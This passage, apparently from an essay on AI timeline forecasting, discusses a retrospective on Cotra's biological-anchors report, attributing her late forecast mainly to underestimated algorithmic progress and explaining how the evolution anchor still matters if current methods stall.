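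Cotra also moved her forecast for very capable AI, from around the 2050s in her report to 2040 in a 2022 update. One reason, judging by a section heading that Ahuja and Schmidt cite from the update, was that deep learning had kept improving with scale without a major counterexample.

The retrospective attributes her late date mainly to underestimating algorithmic progress, and hardly at all to the anchors. She had assumed that methods would improve by about 30% a year, but the actual rate was about 200%. She had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a model from 2012 had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate than that because she expected harder problems to see less progress, but later research found that methods improve faster on hard tasks, where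 researchers haven't yet found all the easy improvements.

An error in a growth rate compounds, so over 30 years the difference between 30% and 200% a year comes to eleven orders of magnitude, almost as much as the thirteen that separate the lifetime and evolution hypotheses. When John Crox put more recent growth rates into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. By contrast, in the retrospective, removing every anchor except the medium-horizon neural network barely changes the forecast, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out.

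Evolution's total now matters only to people who expect current methods to reach a dead end. According to the retrospective, most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and the later ones tend to come from this group. If this group is right, developers can't extrapolate from today's models, and evolution's one success becomes one of the few remaining guides to how much computation would be enough. The resources the environment required and the role of luck also matter most in that case.
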